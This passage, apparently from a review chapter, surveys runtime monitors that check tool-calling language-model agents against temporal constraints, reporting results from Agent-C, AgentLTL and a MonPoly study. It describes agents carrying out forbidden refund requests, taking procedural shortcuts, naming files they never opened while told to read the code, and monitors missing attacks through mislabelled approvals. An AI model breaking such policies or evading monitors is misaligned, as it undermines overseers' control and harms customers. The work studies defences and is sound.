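Designers also have to decide how much a self-checking agent should monitor. In *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement*, Anderson and Perlis propose a broad form of monitoring, the *metacognitive loop*, to make agents less brittle when something unexpected happens. The agent notices that something is amiss, assesses the problem and guides a solution into place. *Toward Domain-Neutral Human-Level Metacognition* defines an anomaly as a discrepancy between what the agent expects and what it observes. The agent may respond by ignoring the anomaly, getting help or proceeding by trial and error.

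Costantini contrasts this continuous monitoring of the agent's whole state with her own method, which tests only the aspects that a designer considers important. The loop can reveal problems that nobody wrote a constraint for. For example, it can detect that a delivery robot took five minutes to cross a corridor it usually crosses in one. The robot then has to work out whether the cause is a failing motor or a crowd of visitors, which takes more computation than testing a constraint.

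An expectation is also different from a requirement. An agent that plans to open the medicine cabinet without authorisation expects the door to open, so there is no anomaly when it does, even though the action was forbidden. An unexpectedly early delivery is an anomaly but violates no requirement. A designer who wants to rule out particular actions therefore still needs constraints.

The two methods could work together, with an anomaly prompting the agent to test the relevant constraints ahead of schedule. But the loop is also part of the agent and can share its faults. If the thermometer reads two degrees too high, the agent heats the office to only 18 degrees, gets the reading of 20 it expected, and finds no anomaly.

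## Evidence from language-model agents that call tools

A language model only produces text, so an agent built on one needs another program, the *runtime*, to carry out its actions. The runtime can log each action and can block it. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) tested constraints on live agents this way. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) replayed recorded runs through a monitor without running any agent.

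### From a tool call to an event

The runtime gives the model a list of tools, such as one that looks up a customer and one that issues a refund. To use a tool, the model writes a *tool call*, a structured request with the tool's name and arguments. The runtime runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. Elkoussy and Perez record each call as an event with four parts:

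$$c_i=(n_i,\,a_i,\,r_i,\,i)$$

Here $n_i$ is the tool's name, $a_i$ the arguments, $r_i$ the result and $i$ the position of the call in the run. The event has no timestamp, so a constraint can require an action within ten calls but not within ten minutes.

The following invented run comes from a shop's customer-service agent.

| Position | Tool | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | find customer | Ana's email address | customer 17 |
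| 1 | get order | order 52 | placed by customer 17, paid by card |
| 2 | issue refund | order 52, to the card | refund made |

The constraint is that the agent must verify the customer's identity before it issues a refund:

$$\forall i\,\Big(n_i=\text{issue refund}\ \Rightarrow\ \exists j<i\,\big(n_j=\text{find customer}\,\wedge\, r_j=\text{owner}(a_i)\big)\Big)$$

where $\text{owner}(a_i)$ is the customer who placed the order named in the refund call. Before the runtime carries out the refund, the monitor provisionally adds the call to the record and tests the formula. The lookup at position 0 returned customer 17, who placed order 52, so the refund goes ahead.

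The formula has to compare the lookup's result with the owner of the order. If it required only an earlier lookup, a lookup that found nobody or found a different customer would satisfy it. Kamath and colleagues use a constraint for viewing an order that requires an earlier lookup whose result matches the order's owner. An email address is still weak proof of identity, because anyone who knows Ana's address can pass this check.

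When the monitor checks the refund call, the call has a name and arguments but no result yet. Agent-C, built by Kamath and colleagues, therefore lets constraints use results only from earlier calls. If a constraint needs a fact that no call has returned, Agent-C can get it from a read-only function supplied by the tool's developers. One such function checks whether a refund is going to the payment method the customer used for the order.

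The identity constraint forbids an action under a certain condition. Suppose the shop also requires the agent to send a confirmation after every refund. Agent-C blocks a call only if no continuation of the run could satisfy the constraints, so it doesn't decide whether the agent has met this requirement until the model tries to finish. If the agent hasn't sent the confirmation by then, the run ends in an error state. The error reveals the omission, but the customer still has no confirmation. Kamath and colleagues' proof that whole runs comply covers only runs that end normally.

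### Rules on a single call

Many existing safeguards test one call at a time. Kekatos and colleagues give as examples AgentSpec and Progent, which are languages for writing rules about an agent's next call, and GuardAgent, which generates checking code from a store of knowledge. A typical rule blocks payments above a certain amount or limits the agent to a list of permitted tools.

A rule that checks only the current call can enforce some policies, such as a limit of 500 euros per refund. But it can't enforce the identity check, because the refund call looks the same whether or not a lookup came before it.

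Programmers can get around this by having their code set an "identity verified" flag to true when a lookup succeeds, which the refund rule then reads. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that some AgentSpec rules take history into account, and that a rule system with stored data could make the same checks as a temporal logic. With stored data, though, the programmer has to write and maintain the bookkeeping for each policy. A flag that doesn't include the customer's number, for example, would let an agent verify Ana and then refund Ben. In a temporal formula, the requirement that the two customers match is part of the constraint, and a general-purpose monitor does the bookkeeping.

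### Agent-C: blocking a call while the model writes it

Agent-C tests each call with an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together. If a call fails and the model is open, Agent-C can delete the call and have the model continue from the point just before it. Outsiders don't have enough access to closed models to do this, so Agent-C discards the whole answer and prompts the model again. After a set number of failed attempts, the agent receives an error message instead.

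Kamath and colleagues tested live agents on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which a second language model plays the customer. It has 115 tasks for a shop and 50 for an airline, and each set has a written policy. They compared Agent-C with two other safeguards, AgentSpec and DynaGuard, and with using no safeguard. DynaGuard is a language model that reads the policy in English and judges each action. The table gives average percentages over three trials.

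| Model and safeguard | Shop: followed policy | Shop: followed policy and completed task | Airline: followed policy | Airline: followed policy and completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, none | 37.7 | 25.5 | 35.3 | 17.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, DynaGuard | 77.1 | 9.6 | 69.4 | 17.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec | 84.1 | 37.4 | 79.3 | 38.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, Agent-C | 100 | 53.3 | 100 | 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, none | 93.0 | 76.5 | 70.0 | 42.0 |
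| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C | 100 | 80.5 | 100 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5, none | 91.9 | 71.0 | 71.3 | 38.0 |
| GPT-5, Agent-C | 100 | 73.6 | 100 | 42.8 |

Agent-C's design guarantees its 100% result. The result confirms that the program works, but it can't show that the constraints cover everything in the written policy.

The effect on task success is harder to determine from these figures, because a completed task counts only if the agent also followed the policy. Without a safeguard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the task and followed the policy in 76.5% of shop runs, and broke the policy in another 7.0%. It may have completed the task in some of those runs too, so its total completion rate was between 76.5% and 83.5%. The 80.5% with Agent-C lies inside that range, so enforcement may have raised or lowered the number of completed tasks. For Qwen3-32B the range is much wider, from 25.5% to 87.8%.

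Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 shop tasks and 17 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids. Without a safeguard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29.4% of the shop runs and GPT-5 in 3.9%, but neither did with Agent-C.

All the violations Kamath and colleagues describe are forbidden actions, such as showing order details before identifying the customer or sending a refund to a different payment method. They don't report separate figures for omitted actions, so their results provide little evidence of how often agents leave out a required step.

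Enforcement made the agents slower. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took an average of 333 seconds without a safeguard and 480 with Agent-C, an increase of 44%. The average was 409 seconds with AgentSpec and 494 with DynaGuard. Some of the extra time may come from the policy itself, since an agent that has to identify the customer first makes more calls. Memory use rose by only 3%.

Agent-C also worked better when it had access to the model's internals. Kamath and colleagues tested both ways of replacing a bad call on the smaller Qwen3-8B. With access to the internals, the model completed 42.1% of shop tasks within the policy. When Agent-C had to prompt the model again instead, the model completed 36.5% and produced about two-thirds more text.

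### AgentLTL: one set of constraints for measuring, blocking and training

Agent-C gives a yes-or-no verdict on each call. Elkoussy and Perez also wanted to measure how closely an agent followed a procedure, so they gave every constraint a weight and defined a compliance score:

$$C=1-\frac{\text{total weight of the violated constraints}}{\text{total weight of all constraints}}$$

For the refund agent, the weights could be 3 for the identity check, 2 for refunding to the right payment method and 1 for the confirmation. An agent that omits only the confirmation scores $1-1/6\approx0.83$, and one that skips only the identity check scores 0.5. But if the designer adds twenty minor constraints with a weight of 1 each, an agent that skips only the identity check loses 3 points out of 26 and scores 0.88, so an agent can get a high score despite a serious violation.

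The score also combines forbidden and omitted actions, so the published scores can't be divided into the two kinds of error. One constraint in AgentLTL requires the agent to call a tool exactly $n$ times, so a missing call and an extra call both violate it. Another requires one tool and forbids an alternative.

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven live models on 12 artificial procedures, each at five levels of difficulty. The tools have neutral names and do simple arithmetic. In one procedure, the agent has to keep calling a tool and adding up the results until the total reaches a target. Correct runs need between 2 and 50 calls. Each model did 360 runs in each of three settings:

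- In the baseline, nothing blocked the agent's calls.
- In *block-and-warn*, the runtime blocked a violating call and warned the model, but let the call through if the model immediately repeated it unchanged.
- In *soft-block*, the runtime also ended the run after three violations of the same constraint.

| Model | Compliance, baseline | Compliance, block-and-warn | Correct answers, baseline | Correct answers, block-and-warn | Correct answers, soft-block |
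|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 32.5% | 30.0% | 27.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 50.8% | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 43.3% | 40.3% | 41.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 55.6% | 78.6% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 98.9% | 84.2% | 91.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 94.4% | 71.1% | 64.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 82.8% | 76.7% | 59.7% |

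Block-and-warn raised compliance for five of the seven models but lowered accuracy (the share of correct answers) for five. Elkoussy and Perez report that accuracy rose by about two points on average, but only because Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved so much. Soft-block lowered accuracy for every model, by 13 points on average.

The results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro show how blocking can do harm. Without blocking, the model satisfied only 15.3% of the checks on the overall order of calls, yet 94.4% of its answers were correct, so most of these tasks didn't require the prescribed order to get the right answer. Elkoussy and Perez suggest that models take shortcuts, such as making several calls at once when the procedure requires them one after another. In a refund, however, the order itself matters, and a correct amount doesn't make up for a missing identity check.

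The live check may also have been too strict. Under AgentLTL's definition, a monitor should block a call only if no later calls could satisfy the constraint. Constraints that require some call with particular arguments should therefore never cause a block, and neither should those that require a sequence of calls but allow other calls in between, because the agent can always make the missing calls later. Yet these two groups produced 92% of the roughly 135,000 violations recorded under block-and-warn. The monitor must therefore have applied a stricter test, perhaps that each call match the next step of a model solution. That would block harmless detours and could explain some of the lost answers.

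Blocking can't make an agent take an action it would otherwise omit, but training might, because the score at the end of a run also reflects what the agent left out. Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 300 short examples. The compliance score made up half of the reward, and correct answers and similarity to a model solution made up a quarter each. On the full benchmark, without any blocking, compliance rose from 0.562 to 0.775 and correct answers from 13.4% to 57.2%. On two types of procedure left out of training, correct answers rose from 7.7% to 46.2%.

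This gain can't be attributed to the constraints alone, because two other measures contributed to the reward. Training also made the model worse at tasks with loops inside loops, where the number of correct answers fell from six to one out of seven. Nor does training guarantee that a model will satisfy the constraints. With a score of 0.775, the trained model still violated constraints that carry more than a fifth of the total weight.

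### Answers without the required reading

Another experiment by Elkoussy and Perez comes closer to measuring omitted actions. They asked three models 160 questions about where a function or class is defined in 16 open-source Python projects. The agents could list folders and open files, and were instructed to read the code and not rely on memory. The constraint required every file, function or other identifier in the answer to appear in a file the agent had opened.

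Across the 1,917 runs, no model gave a correct answer that also satisfied this constraint in more than 4.1% of its runs. Qwen3.5-397B answered correctly in 49.7% of its runs under the normal instructions, but none of those answers satisfied the constraint. In one run, a different model listed three folders of the plotting library Matplotlib and then named a file it had never opened. The answer was wrong because the function was in a folder it hadn't looked at.

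An agent might fail without skipping a step if it opens the right file but then mentions one name from memory, which is enough to fail the whole answer. The models did better on well-known projects, where 52.0% of their answers were correct under the normal instructions, compared with 24.0% on little-known ones. This fits the idea that they were often recalling code from their training, although the well-known projects also differ in size and complexity.

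When the agents were given stricter instructions to answer "I don't know" if they hadn't found the answer in a file, more runs satisfied the constraint, but mostly because the agents refused to answer. A refusal contains no names, so there is nothing in it to check. To measure whether agents do the required reading, a designer would need a second constraint requiring the agent to open a relevant file before it answers or refuses.

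### What recorded runs show about temporal constraints

Kekatos and colleagues asked whether temporal constraints detect more than rules on single calls. They used collections of runs that other researchers had published. AgentDojo has about 36,700 runs of agents doing tasks such as banking and office work, some of them under attack. STAC has 483 sequences of calls that each end in a harmful action.

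MonPoly, an existing program, checked these records against five constraints. Each forbids one type of risky action without earlier approval: deleting things, switching off protection, making payments, sending data out, or changing devices or settings. All five concern forbidden actions, so the study contains no evidence about required actions that an agent fails to take.

The main AgentDojo figures come from 6,803 runs by the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. The monitor flagged 70.1% of the 1,931 successful attacks. It also flagged 29.3% of the 123 runs without an attack, but with so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 38%. On STAC, it flagged the harmful action in 71.8% of the sequences, but STAC has no harmless runs for calculating a false-alarm rate.

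False alarms at this rate would overwhelm the real ones. If one run in a hundred contained a successful attack, the share of alarms that were genuine would be

$$\frac{0.01\times0.701}{0.01\times0.701+0.99\times0.293}\approx 2.4\%$$

Kekatos and colleagues consider the five constraints suitable for selecting runs that a person should look at, but not for blocking calls automatically.

These figures provide almost no evidence about the value of temporal logic. AgentDojo's runs contain no approvals, so "a payment without an earlier approval" describes every payment. As Kekatos and colleagues point out, a list of keywords would have given identical verdicts. The approvals are missing because the user writes only one message, at the start of each run, and has no later chance to approve anything. Of 1,980 recorded runs from τ-bench, where the customer takes part throughout, 52.5% contain permission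 from the customer before the agent changes any data.

The record of past events helped when it contained the necessary facts. In the banking tasks, a refined constraint flagged a payment only if the recipient had not appeared in earlier account data. In the office tasks, a similar constraint flagged an email only if the recipient was not in the user's contacts.

| Constraint | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
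|---|---|---|
| any payment | 79.2% | 11 of 25 (44.0%) |
| payment to an unknown recipient | 70.0% | 6 of 25 (24.0%) |
| any sending of data | 42.5% | 7 of 46 (15.2%) |
| email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 5 of 46 (10.9%) |

Kekatos and colleagues also combined harmless runs from many models and found that the refined constraints removed 75 false alarms in 700 banking runs and 37 in 1,376 office runs, and added none. They report that these differences are highly significant, but the refined constraints are narrower versions of the simple ones, so they could only remove alarms. The size of the improvement, about 11 percentage points in banking and 3 in office work, matters more than its statistical significance. When both refined constraints ran together with the others on all of GPT-4o's AgentDojo tasks, false alarms fell modestly, from 29.0% to 24.2%, and detection fell from 69.9% to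 69.4%.

A live monitor could have intervened in many of these attacks. In 52.4% of the successful ones, the agent violated a constraint before the final harmful call, and in another 17.7% it did so at that call. The recordings can't show what the agent would have done after a block, or how many harmless tasks false alarms would have disrupted. The AgentLTL experiments suggest that neither effect is easy to predict.

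None of the attack collections has time-stamps, so nobody can use them to test deadlines. Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own short logs to show that MonPoly can handle time limits, for example by flagging data sent out 48 hours after the user consented, despite a 24-hour limit. These logs show what MonPoly's language can express but don't measure how well it works in practice. The researchers recommend that future collections record twelve facts about each event, including the time, any approval and the source of the data. Without the source, text written by an outsider could pass for reliable account data.

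Speed wasn't a problem. MonPoly processed at least 52,000 events per second and used no more than 14 megabytes of memory.

### The meaning of free text

These constraints all test the names, arguments and results of calls. A refund agent can satisfy them all and still tell a customer the wrong deadline for returning goods. In about 29% of the STAC cases, the harm lies in what a text says or in how the agent interprets a result. Kekatos and colleagues also tried their five constraints on R-Judge, a collection of 571 agent records in which most of the unsafe records involve this kind of harm, such as bad advice or private information in a message. The monitor flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones, so an alarm was only weak evidence that a record was unsafe.

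Designers can record parts of the conversation as events. τ-bench's policies require the agent to get the customer's explicit agreement before certain actions, but customers agree in ordinary sentences. Kamath and colleagues therefore added a tool that only records that the customer has agreed. A constraint can then require a call to this tool before any of those actions.

But the model decides when to call the tool. If the customer writes "yes, but not to that card" and the model treats this as agreement, the record contains an approval the customer never gave, and the constraint passes. A button the customer has to press would give the monitor independent evidence.

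### Who writes the constraints

Costantini cites the view that deciding what to monitor is "the biggest bottleneck to successful deployment" of runtime verification, and offers her own language as a partial answer. The newer studies haven't solved this problem. In AgentLTL's benchmark, a program works out the correct run for each task and generates the constraints from it. Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that domain experts would have to write the constraints in real use, but did not study what mistakes those experts would make.

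Kekatos and colleagues report that their program mistook some tool calls for approvals because it recognised approvals by looking for certain strings in tool names. One string was "ack", for "acknowledge", which also occurs in the name of the messaging service Slack. The program therefore counted 595 calls that added or removed Slack users as approvals, which switched off all five constraints for the rest of the run. After they corrected this, detection in the Slack tasks rose from 40.3% to 63.9%. A mistake like this is easy to overlook because it suppresses alarms instead of raising false ones.

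How tools are classified can matter more than the choice of logic. Kekatos and colleagues classified 54 tools by hand, and their keyword method agreed on 47 of them. Replacing the keyword labels with the hand-made ones raised detection on AgentDojo from 70.1% to 79.9% and false alarms from 29.3% to 43.9%. This change in false alarms is about three times as large as the change from refining the constraints.

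Language models may be able to write some of the constraints. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate τ-bench's written shop policy into Agent-C's language. With the resulting constraints, Qwen3-8B followed the policy in 100% of ordinary shop tasks and completed 42.1% of them, the same rates as with human-written constraints. Claude's version included some unnecessary checks that the human-written one did not.

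This evidence is encouraging but limited. It covers one policy, and the customers in the tasks ask for nothing forbidden. A missing constraint would matter most when a customer does ask for something forbidden, and Kamath and colleagues could have tried the generated constraints on the 17 such tasks they had for the shop.

Translation also involves decisions that a written policy may leave open. "Verify the customer's identity" doesn't specify which tool to use, which result counts as success or how long the verification lasts. Elkoussy and Perez avoid automatic translation and have people write constraints in terms of the available tools and their arguments, so the writer has to decide which tool to use and which result counts as success. The writer can't set how long the verification lasts, because the events don't record time.

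A designer can test constraints on old records before using them to block actions, no matter who wrote the constraints. The records should include runs in which the agent broke the policy, both by doing something forbidden and by leaving out a required step. If someone who knows the policy marks the violations first, comparing those marks with the monitor's verdicts will reveal missing constraints and ones that are too strict.
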